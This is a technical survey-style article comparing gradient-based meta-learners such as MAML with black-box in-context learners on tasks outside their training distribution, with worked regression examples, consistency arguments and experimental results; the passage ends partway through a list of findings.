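# Gradient-based and black-box meta-learners on tasks outside their training distribution

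## Two kinds of meta-learner and what it means to extrapolate

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Each task is a small learning problem, such as sorting pictures of two animals after seeing a handful of each, fitting a curve through five points, or finding the way out of an unfamiliar maze. Ordinary training produces a model for one such task, whereas a meta-learner starts each new task with what the earlier tasks had in common already built in.

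Meta-learning dates from the 1980s, but much current work descends from two designs that appeared within months of each other in 2016 and 2017. The gradient-based design learns good starting weights for a neural network, then adapts them to each new task by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the network's error. The black-box design feeds the new task's data into a network as input without changing its weights, so any learning happens in the network's computation. Large language models do this when they pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning.

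Both designs can do well on new tasks that resemble the training tasks, but good scores on such tasks don't show whether either design will keep working on tasks that are unlike the training tasks.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

A meta-learner has two nested loops. The inner loop learns one task from that task's data. The outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the inner loop so that it learns better. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) applies this division even to systems that consist of a single network, where the code does not separate the two loops.

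In each round, the outer loop draws a task from the task distribution, which is the set of training tasks and their probabilities. It splits the task's data in two, and the inner loop learns from one part. The outer loop then measures the error on the other part and changes the shared parameters to reduce that error. A task plays the role that a single example plays in ordinary training.

The usual theory assumes that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Vettoruzzo, Bouguelia and colleagues (2023), in *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning*, give this assumption as the reason the methods work with so few labelled examples. The assumption fails in task extrapolation, where the test task lies outside the support, the set of tasks with non-zero probability in training. The outer loop scores inner loops only on training tasks, so two inner loops that agree on all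 of those tasks receive the same score, however much they differ elsewhere.

### Learning a starting point: MAML

The standard gradient-based meta-learner is MAML, short for Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its inner loop takes the shared starting weights θ and moves them one step downhill on the new task's loss L:

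θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ)

Here α is the step size and ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss on the task's data. The model then predicts with θ′. The outer loop adjusts θ with a step size β of its own, adding up over a batch of training tasks i:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

The sum evaluates the weights *after* adaptation, on fresh data from each task, while the update changes the weights *before* adaptation. MAML therefore searches for weights that perform well on a task after one or a few gradient steps, rather than weights that are already good at any particular task.

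This requires differentiating through a gradient step. By the chain rule, one task's contribution to the outer update is (I − α∇²L(θ)) times the gradient at θ′, where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tried a first-order version that drops the second derivatives and needs less computation. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the same scheme applies, but the gradient for the step is estimated from a few episodes of the new task.

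### Learning the whole procedure: RL², SNAIL and transformers

A black-box meta-learner has no separate update. Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, write its prediction ŷ for a query x* as

ŷ = g(D, x*; φ)

where D is the task's dataset and φ the network's weights. The outer loop trains φ. At test time φ stays fixed, and D is simply part of the input.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), an early example from reinforcement learning, trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network receives the current state, its last action, the reward and a flag marking the end of an episode. The hidden state persists across episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes. The outer loop maximizes total reward over all episodes of a task, which encourages the network to explore early and use what it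 finds later. On slot-machine problems drawn from the training distribution, with ten arms and a hundred pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 83.5, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method proven optimal in a closely related setting.

A recurrent network must compress all its past experience into a state vector of fixed size. SNAIL (*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, 2017) reduces this limitation by alternating convolutions over time with attention, which lets the network retrieve information from specific earlier moments. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, uses attention throughout and has direct access to every example. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer from scratch on random linear functions of 20 variables, giving it input-output pairs followed by a query. Ordinary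 least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, needs 20 noiseless examples to reach zero error on such a function. The transformer's error was 0.02 at 20 examples and 0.0006 at 40.

### Designs in between

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) writes every meta-learner, including MAML and the transformer, as f(x, g(D)). The function g turns the task's data D into a representation of the task, and f uses that representation to answer the query x. Designs differ in which of the two functions the outer loop learns and which the designer fixes in advance.

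| Design | What g does with the data | What g hands on | What the outer loop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Gradient descent | Weights | Nothing |
| MAML | Gradient descent from a learned start | Weights | The starting weights |
| Learned loss | Gradient descent on a learned loss | Weights | The loss |
| Learned optimizer | Learned updates, computed from gradients | Weights | The update rule |
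| Hypernetwork | One network writes another's weights | Weights | The writing network |
| In-context learning | Passes it on unchanged | The examples themselves | The predictor f |

Mittal and colleagues do not list learned loss functions, but these clearly fit into the formula next to MAML. The inner loop still uses gradient descent, but it minimizes a loss learned by the outer loop instead of one chosen by a person.

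Further down the table, designers specify less of the inner loop, and unfamiliar tasks can cause failures in a different part of it. With a learned loss, gradient descent can minimize the loss and still reach the wrong answer, because a low loss meant success only on the training tasks. A learned optimizer has the right loss, but its updates may stop reducing it. In-context learning has no explicit loss at test time to check the answer against.

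The split between f and g is partly a convention. Mittal and colleagues point out that f could do all of g's work, but not the reverse, because g never sees the query. They assign g all the work that does not depend on the query. A recurrent network like RL² still fits this split awkwardly, because the same weights update the memory and process the current observation.

### How a task can differ from training

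"Outside the training distribution" covers several quite different situations.

The clearest kind of extrapolation takes a parameter beyond its training range. Finn and Levine trained on sine curves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 5 and phases from 0 to π, then tested on amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. A racing game on a wetter track than any in training is another example. The task keeps the same form and a number changes, so we can say how far the new task is from the training range.

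There is no such number for a new dataset. Mittal and colleagues trained learners to classify handwritten digits and tested them on pictures of clothing. One transformer, learning in context in a single pass, misclassified 31.9 per cent of the clothing, compared with a baseline of 22.8 per cent for the same design trained on clothing tasks. Raw error can mislead. In the same experiments, a transformer trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, had 43.0 per cent error on new ImageNet tasks but only 19.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, which it was not trained on. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, whereas the ImageNet tasks had up to a hundred.

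A new dataset sometimes contains symbols that the network has no input for. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) contrasts how this affects MAML and MLC, a network that learns compositional language tasks in context. With MAML, one can add rows to the table of word vectors and train them by gradient descent on the new task. MLC has no step at test time that could do the same. The explicit update is an advantage here because it gives MAML a way to try to learn the new symbols, but how well it learns them depends on the new examples.

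In a new environment, either the effects of actions or the layout changes. A reinforcement learner must collect D itself, unlike the learners in the prediction tasks above, which are given it. If its way of exploring no longer suits the environment, it may collect a D with no useful information, and then even a perfect inner loop can learn little from it.

### Two curves

A learner degrades gracefully if its error grows slowly as tasks move away from the training distribution and still falls as it sees more examples from the task. If E(d, n) is the error on a task at distance d from the support of the training distribution after n examples, the first condition concerns the distance curve, which plots E against d at a fixed n. The second concerns the data curve, which plots E against n at a fixed distance outside the support.

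A learner can pass one test and fail the other. If E rises slowly with d but does not fall as n grows, the learner is only slightly wrong near the edge of the training distribution, but no amount of data will correct it. Error that falls with n and then levels off counts as graceful by this definition. Consistency is a stronger requirement, under which the learner must reach the right answer on any task given enough data.

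Plots in this literature often put the number of gradient steps on the horizontal axis, which is different from the number of examples. Hoppmann and Scholz distinguish adaptation speed (improvement per training iteration) from sample efficiency (improvement per example). When Finn and Levine show error falling over additional gradient steps, every step reuses the same five data points, so the curve shows the effect of more computation but not whether a sixth data point would help.

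### A worked example

Suppose each task has the form y = ax with its own slope a, and the training slopes are uniform between 0 and 5. The test task has a = 8. Three inner loops that are all sensible on the training tasks behave very differently on this one.

The **posterior mean** learner averages over the slopes that were possible in training, weighting each by how well it fits the data. Slopes above 5 had zero probability in training, so they have zero weight now. Suppose the learner's noise model has a standard deviation of 1 and every example is the point (1, 8). Its estimate is about 4.72 after one example, 4.97 after ten and 4.997 after a hundred. More data only moves the estimate closer to 5, so its squared error at x = 1 approaches 9.

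Gradient descent starts from a slope of 2.5, the middle of the training range. MAML would learn this starting point because, with every input at x = 1, the average squared error after a step is smallest when the start is the mean slope. The loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.5. At x = 1 each step halves the remaining error, so it falls from 5.5 to 2.75 after one step and to about 0.17 after five. The squared error is 7.56 after one step and 0.03 after five.

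**Least squares.** This learner divides the sum of xy by the sum of x². It gets 8 at once, from a single noiseless example.

Squared errors at x = 1 for several true slopes trace out the distance curve:

| Learner | a = 4 (in range) | a = 6 | a = 8 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, unlimited data | 0 | 1 | 9 | 49 |
| Gradient descent, one step | 0.56 | 3.06 | 7.56 | 22.56 |
| Gradient descent, five steps | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
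| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single gradient step does worse than the stuck learner at a = 6 and does better only when a is above 7.5. The advantage of gradient descent here is that it can take more steps.

Gradient descent still converges however far the slope moves, but it can diverge when the inputs change, because a step size that suited the old inputs may be too large for the new ones. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5x², which is a half at x = 1. If the new task's data sit at x = 3, the factor is −3.5, and the error grows in magnitude from 5.5 to about 19 and then to about 67.

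### What a black box turns out to contain

The posterior mean and least squares both map a dataset and a query to a prediction, so a black-box network could compute either. The term "black-box" describes where the learning happens, but not which of the two the network computes.

Training does not favor the learner that extrapolates, either. On noiseless tasks with slopes between 0 and 5, both learners find the right slope from one example and earn the same outer-loop score. When the examples are noisy, the posterior mean has the lower average error on the training tasks, which is the starting point of the Bayesian account of learned learners. Training then, if anything, favors the learner whose slope estimates stop at 5.

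Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on weight vectors two and three times as long as those in training. With 40 examples, the error was 0.0006 at the training length, 0.0016 at twice that length and 0.0278 at three times. The last increase was seventeenfold, and they tested no larger factor. They took these results, together with those from several other shifts, as a sign that the network had learned linear regression with some generality. The training weights came from a normal distribution, so no weight vector was outside the support, though one three times the usual length would almost never appear in training.

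Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) report an experiment closer to the slope example in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. They trained a transformer of the same size on straight lines whose slope and intercept both lay between −1 and 1, with a sharp cutoff at those limits, and then widened the range at test time. The mean squared error was 0.000009 on the training range, 0.04 when the range doubled, 0.62 when it tripled and 27 at ten times the width, where always predicting zero would give an error of about 44. Least squares stayed exact on every range. The averages for the wider ranges slightly understate the network's error on lines outside the training range, because they include some lines from inside it, which make up a quarter of the lines in the doubled range.

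That rules out least squares, but the network was not computing the posterior mean either. In an earlier study of linear functions, *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) found that their transformers' predictions never went beyond certain "boundary values", which were often close to the largest and smallest outputs in training. A learner stuck at slope 5 would still predict 50 at x = 10, but these networks limited the prediction itself, whatever the slope or input. This third kind of failure would be hard to predict from the training objective.

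The ceiling depends on the training tasks, which fits the observation in *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) that in-context learning on unfamiliar tasks depends strongly on how well training covered the space of tasks. When Naim and colleagues trained on a wider range of slopes and inputs, the boundary values moved outward, but the networks lost precision on the narrow range that the earlier networks had handled almost perfectly.

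## The case for an explicit gradient step

Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and their co-authors made the main argument for gradient-based meta-learners. Gradient descent is a fixed procedure that lowers the loss on whatever task it is applied to, so it works the same way on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones. The inner loop of a black-box meta-learner is a trained function, and trained functions often fail on inputs unlike their training data.

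Mendonca, Geng and colleagues (2020) make the strongest version of this argument in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift via Model Identification and Experience Relabeling*. They write that a learned adaptation procedure "carries no performance guarantees with out-of-distribution inputs", while a MAML model will improve on any task "under suitable smoothness conditions". According to them, such a model still adapts to a task unlike its training tasks, but more slowly.

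A standard inequality makes the smoothness condition precise. If the gradient of the loss L changes by at most M for each unit of distance that the weights move, then one step of size α gives

L(θ − α∇L(θ)) ≤ L(θ) − α(1 − αM/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

The loss therefore falls whenever α is below 2/M and the gradient is not zero. The inequality does not depend on the task distribution, so the argument still applies to tasks outside its support.

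*A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary robot chef. A black-box chef can change its behavior after one bad experience, so it may learn never to touch a hot surface twice. But if its training included no stoves, it is unlikely to learn to cook on one. A gradient-based chef may burn itself several times before it has a usable estimate of the gradient, but with enough data it could still learn to use the stove.

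*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) compares update rules for reinforcement learning. Rules proposed by a language model did significantly worse than the alternatives on tasks like those in training, but best on unfamiliar ones. These rules all stayed close to PPO, a standard hand-designed method, so the result supports hand-designed structure in general more than the gradient step in particular.

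### Consistency

Improvement alone does not mean that a learner ever reaches the right answer, which is what consistency requires. Finn (2018), in *Learning to Learn with Gradients*, defines it as a limit on the predictions of a learning algorithm f, for every query x* with true answer y*, as the dataset D grows:

f(D, x*) → y* as |D| → ∞

This is only possible if the learner can represent the true function in the first place.

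Finn uses this definition because it is easier to check than how well learners handle tasks slightly outside the training distribution, which interested her but which she judged too hard to measure with limited data. She also expects consistency to matter in practice, because a consistent learner should not do much worse than one that starts from scratch, unless what it learned in training is completely wrong for the task. The definition does not imply this, because it does not bound the error after any finite number of examples.

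Researchers usually classify a method as consistent based on its design. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) lists MAML and two related methods, E-MAML and ProMP, as consistent because all three run gradient descent on the test task. It lists RL² as inconsistent, along with PEARL and VariBAD, which infer a compact description of the task and pass it to a policy with fixed weights. Even with unlimited data, nothing guarantees that RL²'s recurrent network can encode an unfamiliar task in its hidden state, or that its fixed weights will use that state correctly.

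An "inconsistent" learner here is one without a guarantee, and it may still succeed. Least squares is consistent on the slope tasks from the worked example, so a transformer that computed it exactly would be consistent too. Black-box learners also have guarantees of a different kind. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) bounds the gap between one type of transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor, which has the lowest average error over the mixture of tasks. In the slope example, that predictor is the posterior mean, which never exceeds 5, so a transformer that matched it exactly would still be wrong about a slope of 8.

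A gradient step in the inner loop is not enough for consistency either. Mendonca and colleagues use gradient descent to adapt a model of the environment through a short vector that describes the task, then feed this vector to a policy with fixed weights. They note that this does not guarantee consistency, since an unfamiliar task may produce a vector unlike any the policy has seen, so they then train the policy as well. CAVIA, a relative of MAML described in *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also adapts only a vector, so gradient descent cannot solve a task if no value of that vector makes the network compute the right answer.

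The argument assumes that gradient descent is consistent. Finn states that this holds for convex problems (those with no local minima to get stuck in) when the data are separable, numerical issues aside. She has no general proof for neural networks, but she cites evidence that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random part of the data at each step, reaches low *training* error if the network is large and the data plentiful. She therefore claims only that MAML is consistent "insofar as gradient descent is consistent".

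Proofs exist for some networks. In *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate*, Drews and Kohler (2022) study a network made of many smaller networks running in parallel. They prove that its expected squared error goes to zero for any data distribution whose outputs have a finite mean square. The proof requires suitable random starting weights, a small step size, and slightly more steps than one divided by the step size.

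*Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2023) proves a related theorem. Even when the input is a single number, the theorem requires the size of the network to grow faster than the fourth power of the number of examples, and the number of steps faster than the sixth. The proof doesn't require the network to learn useful features. There are so many random subnetworks that some very probably have good inner weights already, and training only has to combine them in the right proportions. The paper calls this "representation guessing".

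MAML uses a network of fixed size, takes a few steps, and starts from weights learned in the outer loop, so these theorems do not cover it.

### How one gradient step can represent any learner

Finn and Levine proved that MAML's fixed update rule does not make it less expressive than a recurrent network, which can in principle compute any function of the dataset and the query. MAML's outer loop controls only the starting weights, but after a single gradient step, a deep enough network can approximate any continuous function of a training example (x, y) and a query x*. The proof constructs such a network.

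The first difficulty is that one gradient step can change each layer in only a very limited way. For a single example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the rank-one matrix abᵀ, where the vector b is the layer's input and the vector a is the error signal backpropagated to its output. After a step of size α, the layer's response to a new input v changes by −αa(b·v), which is always a multiple of the vector a.

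Finn and Levine overcome the rank-one limit on a single layer's update by stacking N layers that act as linear maps. The layers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so they are linear as long as all the values stay non-negative. Together, the layers multiply their input by the product W₁W₂…W_N. When each matrix changes by a rank-one term, the product changes by a sum of N such terms, ignoring terms of order α² and higher, where α is the step size. That sum can have rank N, so a deep stack can store much more about the task than one layer can.

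The construction then divides every layer into three blocks that do not mix. One block carries features of the input forward. Another is zero on the forward pass and carries the label backward as part of the error signal. The remaining block holds a single number, which is zero before the gradient step and non-zero after it, so the network can treat the training input differently from the query. After the step, the block that carried the label contains

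z = −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*)

Here e(y) is a linear function of the label, each Aᵢ is a matrix that depends on the starting weights, and each kᵢ is a number that depends on the input and the query.

The starting weights can make z a complete record of the problem. The construction divides the possible inputs into J cells and the possible queries into L cells. Each kᵢ equals 1 for one pair of cells and 0 for every other pair, and Aᵢ copies the label into a slot reserved for that pair. Then z holds y in a single slot, whose position gives x and x* to the nearest cell. A final network maps z to the answer the target function assigns to it.

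The construction in Finn and Levine's proof takes about one linear layer for each pair of input cell and query cell, so 100 of each would take about 10,000 layers. They call the proof "simple though inefficient".

They also tested whether depth matters in practice, using cubic polynomials with 40 points per task and one gradient step. They varied the network from one to five hidden layers while keeping it at about 40,000 parameters. MAML did clearly better with more depth. A network that received the polynomial's coefficients directly, and so had nothing to learn at test time, did not improve with more than one layer.

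The theorem also restricts the loss, because the network must recover the label from the gradient. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, both work. At a prediction of zero, for example, the gradient of squared error is proportional to the label y. Absolute error fails because its gradient shows only the direction of the error, so labels of 2 and 200 give the same gradient. The hinge loss, also used for classification, has the same problem.

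With several examples, the step averages their gradients, so the result does not depend on their order. MAML can then represent any order-independent function of the dataset, though with squared error and continuous labels this requires that no two examples share the same input. Ignoring order does little harm when the examples are drawn independently. A recurrent network can also use the order, for instance to detect that a task is changing over time.

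### Universality cuts both ways

The same proof weakens the argument about extrapolation. Finn and Levine observe that their construction can "impose any desired post-update function", even when the gradient points in the wrong direction. One such function is the posterior mean from the slope example, so a MAML network could take its one step and then predict as if no slope above 5 existed. The descent inequality does not rule this out, because the construction changes behavior so abruptly after the step that M is enormous and an ordinary step size is far above 2/M.

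A single trained step therefore guarantees little on an unfamiliar task, because the outer loop never tested it there.

A learner that takes only one gradient step may not be consistent, even when the model is simple and the gradient is accurate. If the loss in the slope example averages over examples at x = 1, one step towards a slope of 8 takes the learner to 5.25, whether it has seen one example or a thousand. More data helps only if the learner also takes more steps, so any protection gradient descent offers comes from taking more steps than the outer loop trained.

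Even many gradient steps are not a complete safeguard in theory. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if it starts from weights built for the purpose. In the mechanism described in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), the network stores the algorithm's memory in some of its weights and controls which of them the gradient can change. To change a bit of memory, it guesses the label at random and outputs the opposite. If the guess was right, the output is wrong, and the resulting error signal flips the bit. A network trained by gradient descent can therefore be running any efficient algorithm, including one that fails outside the support. The construction uses a fresh example at every step, whereas MAML reuses the same few, so the result does not carry over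 directly.

Finn and Levine answer the worry about their theorem by arguing that their network needs separate channels only to cope with a misleading loss or dataset. They think a much simpler network will probably be enough if the loss is an ordinary one and its gradient points towards better predictions. They see this as a bias, absent in recurrent meta-learners, towards reasonable learning rules.

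The theorem does not establish this, because it covers only what a network can represent, not what training will find. The reply is still plausible, because outer-loop training is very unlikely to arrive at 10,000 layers of careful routing by accident, and MAML extrapolated better than black-box learners in Finn and Levine's experiments on sine curves and handwritten characters.

A more expressive meta-learner can also perform worse. In a thesis on learned update rules, Huisman examined an LSTM meta-learner, which uses a recurrent network to compute weight updates. It can represent more than MAML, which uses plain gradient descent, yet it failed to find a solution as good as MAML's. Huisman's TURTLE, which is simpler than the LSTM and more expressive than MAML, beat both, including in a test with a shift in the task distribution. Huisman attributes TURTLE's success to second-order gradients,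 which the LSTM meta-learner ignores, so the LSTM's poor result may have more to do with its training than with its flexibility.

### How descent itself can fail

Gradient descent lowers the loss only if the step is small enough for the task. In the slope example, M equals x², so the step size must stay below 2/x², which is 2 at x = 1 and about 0.22 at x = 3, so the step of 0.5 worked at x = 1 but diverged at x = 3. The table shows the size of the slope error after three steps, starting from 5.5.

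| Step size | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5.5 | 236 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.006 |

The smaller step converges in all three columns but is slow at x = 1, where the learner trained. An outer loop that rewards fast learning on the training tasks will favor the larger step.

Extra data can cause the same failure. If the loss sums over examples instead of averaging, each step with n examples at x = 1 multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5n. With two examples, the learner reaches the exact slope in one step. With four, its estimate alternates between 2.5 and 13.5 forever, and with five it diverges. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice, because the loss on the task's own examples rises, and the designer can reduce the step size until the loss falls.

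Mendonca and colleagues argue that descent will eventually reach a local optimum, a point that no small change can improve, but a local optimum may be far from the right answer even if the loss fell along the way. Descent can even stall at a point that is not a local optimum. A model might represent the slope as a product of two weights, uv, that both start at the square root of 2.5. With inputs at x = 1 and a step size of 0.05, gradient descent finds every slope between 0 and 5, as well as 8.

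If the true slope is −8, the two weights receive identical updates, so they stay equal and their product can't go below zero. The predicted slope drops from 2.5 to 0.56, then to 0.18, and settles at 0. The loss falls at every step, but the error never gets below 8, even though the model could represent −8 with two weights of opposite sign. Any small difference between the weights would grow until the predicted slope turned negative. With exactly equal starting weights, however, the learner can fit every training task but not this one, which is outside the support.

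Abbe and Sandon proved a harsher limit using parity functions. A parity function takes n inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies those in a hidden subset. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the subset quickly from examples. Abbe and Sandon gave gradient descent the exact average gradient at each step, which amounts to unlimited data, plus a tiny amount of noise. They showed that a network of practical size then needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than guessing, because different parities are almost uncorrelated and the average gradient therefore contains almost no information about the right one. The result holds for any starting weights, so no outer loop could fix it. Gradient descent on one example at a time can learn parities, but that proof again uses specially built weights.

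When data are scarce, the more common problem is that the learner fits the examples it has but predicts new ones badly. Guiroy, Verma and Pal (2019), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in Gradient-Based Meta-Learning*, studied this in tasks with five classes of photographs and one example of each. They trained a first-order version of MAML for an extra 100 epochs and tested it on classes it had not seen. As training continued, gradient descent brought the adapted networks to ever lower loss on the examples they had learned from, as its defenders say it will, but their accuracy on other images from the same tasks got worse.

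In reinforcement learning the guarantee is weaker still, because the agent has to estimate the gradient from its own episodes. MAML's inner loop uses REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when high reward follows them. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes REINFORCE's guarantees as "rather weak" and notes that a step can even make the policy worse. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that deep reinforcement learning algorithms are typically not consistent in theory. They call MAML consistent by convention, then test whether it is in practice. They find that MAML usually adapts to unfamiliar tasks but fails where its exploration never finds a reward.

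### The starting weights as a prior

A few gradient steps can't move the weights very far, so the starting point strongly influences the result. In *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) interpret the starting weights as the center of a prior, a belief about the new task before any data arrive. The outer loop fits this prior to the training tasks, an approach known as empirical Bayes. *Reconciling meta-learning and continual learning with online mixtures of tasks* (2018) builds on the same interpretation.

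For linear regression with squared error, the correspondence is exact. After k steps from θ, gradient descent gives the weights that a Bayesian would consider most probable, assuming normally distributed noise of variance 1 and a normal prior centered on θ. The spread of the prior depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs. In the slope example, with one example at x = 1, a step size of 0.5 and a start at 2.5, the formula that Grant and colleagues use gives a prior variance of 2ᵏ − 1. One step therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of 1, which makes a slope of 8 almost impossible, while five steps correspond to a standard deviation of about 5.6, which makes 8 plausible.

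This explains why gradient descent differs from the learner stuck at 5, whose prior rules out any higher slope. A normal prior gives every slope some probability, and taking more gradient steps widens the prior. But a confident prior centered on the wrong slope slows the learner down. Xiong and colleagues warn that an agent with a strong bias from training may take longer to adapt to an unfamiliar task than an agent with a weaker one.

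The interpretation also holds only if the step size is suitable. At x = 3 with a step of 0.5, descent diverges and the formula returns a negative variance, which no prior can have.

For neural networks, the correspondence is looser. Grant and colleagues describe the adapted weights as a peak of an implicit posterior, though not necessarily the highest, and give no exact formula for the prior. In the slope example, the prior clearly favors slopes near 2.5. A deep network's starting weights also favor some unfamiliar tasks over others, but it is much harder to work out which ones.

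## The case for a fully learned algorithm trained on many tasks

Supporters of black-box meta-learners attribute poor extrapolation to narrow training, not to the lack of a gradient step. If every training slope lies between 0 and 5, learning that slopes never exceed 5 does not hurt a network's training performance. When the training tasks vary more, such assumptions help less, and the outer loop more strongly favors a procedure that works out each answer from the data. Supporters argue that enough variety produces a general learning algorithm without anyone having to design it by hand.

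The GPICL transformer, trained on a very large number of randomly altered image tasks, is one deliberate attempt to produce a fully learned algorithm. Language models may have acquired something similar from the variety of their training text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on any set of sequences whose earlier parts help predict the later ones will produce some form of in-context learning. Its examples include working out what a pronoun refers to, following instructions and continuing a time series. Even a network trained only to repeat a vector after a delay can repeat vectors it never saw in training.

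Training on a wide range of tasks could help by bringing the test tasks inside the support of the training distribution, so that the learner no longer has to extrapolate. A more ambitious claim is that it produces an algorithm that also works on tasks outside the support, but the standard theory of what black-box learners compute suggests that perfect training would not produce such an algorithm.

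### The Bayesian account

In 2019 Ortega and colleagues argued that a black-box meta-learner that fully minimizes its training loss must be Bayes-optimal. For squared error the reasoning is short. If the outer loop draws tasks w with probability p(w), it is minimizing an estimate of

E[(g(D, x*) − y*)²]

where the average runs over tasks, datasets D, queries x* and true answers y*. For any particular dataset and query, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average of y* over all the tasks that could have produced the data, weighted by their posterior probability

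p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

Tasks outside the support have p(w) = 0 and get no weight, so the ideal learner is the posterior mean from the slope example.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction problems and four slot-machine problems, all simple enough that they could calculate the optimal behavior. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions were almost identical to the optimal ones, and on the slot-machine problems the networks earned almost as much reward as the optimal strategy.

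The match extended to the networks' memory. A learner can predict a biased coin optimally by remembering only how many heads and tails it has seen. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to translate this kind of optimal memory into the LSTM's hidden state, then computed the LSTM's output from the translated state. The output still matched the optimal prediction, and the translation also worked in the other direction. Untrained LSTMs showed no such resemblance.

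These experiments support the theory on familiar tasks but do not test extrapolation. In one of the slot-machine problems, for instance, training covered every payout probability from 0 to 1, so no machine of that type could lie outside the training range. Such full coverage is also the simplest argument for wide training, because an ideal Bayesian learner trained on every possible coin can learn any coin's bias, given enough tosses.

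The theory does not settle how a trained network behaves on tasks outside the support. If the labels in the slope example contain no noise, the point (1, 8) never occurs in training, so the loss does not constrain the network's response to it. With noisy labels such a point could occur, but a long run of them would be so rare that the network's response would hardly affect the loss. A real network may therefore depart from the posterior mean on these datasets with almost no increase in loss, and only experiments can show what it does instead.

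### Training on part of a sphere

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that transformers can generalize to tasks outside the support of their training distribution, in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on linear functions y = w·x with 10 inputs, using contexts of 50 examples. Every task vector w had length 1, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came only from a cap of this sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere when φ is 90° and all of it when φ is 180°.

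Goddard and colleagues trained twelve networks, with half-angles from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°, and tested each on narrow bands of tasks at increasing distances from the pole. Networks trained with half-angles below about 120° did well inside their cap and got worse outside it. Above about 120°, the error was low and roughly the same at every test angle, even for tasks almost opposite the pole. Adding label noise with a variance of 0.25 moved the change to about 135°.

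An ideal Bayesian learner could not do this. Goddard and colleagues point out that the best it could do on a task outside the cap is to choose the closest vector inside. The expected squared error is then the squared distance between the two vectors. This distance and the share of the sphere that each cap covers both follow from the geometry.

| Half-angle of cap | Share of sphere covered, 10 dimensions | Share covered, 3 dimensions | Error of the closest vector in the cap, for a task at 175° |
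|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 15% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 75% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99.3% | 85% | 0.47 |

The transformers beat this benchmark at 175° once the cap reached 45°, well before the change at 120°. This is weak evidence, since a learner that always predicted zero would have an error of 1 and would also beat the benchmark for the smaller caps. The transformers trained on caps larger than 120° are much stronger evidence, because their error was far below both the benchmark and 1.

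The share of tasks covered in training cannot explain the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten. In three dimensions, a 120° cap leaves out a quarter of all tasks. In ten, as the table shows, it leaves out only about 6 per cent, and a network gains little on its training tasks by learning to rule out so small a region. Goddard and colleagues offer no theory of what does set the threshold.

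The networks trained on narrower caps were less general, but with only a few examples in the context, they beat least squares on tasks from their own cap because they had learned roughly where the answer lay. The networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares, except that their error did not drop to exactly zero after ten examples. Noise makes prior knowledge more useful, which may be why the networks needed a wider cap to become general in the noisy version.

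In these experiments every context had a new task. To see whether the number of distinct tasks also matters, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 more networks, varying the cap and limiting the number of tasks to between 4 and 2,048. The results fell into three regions:

- With too few tasks, the networks fitted the training tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cap. Wide caps needed more tasks to avoid this.
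- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they learned new tasks inside the cap but not outside it.
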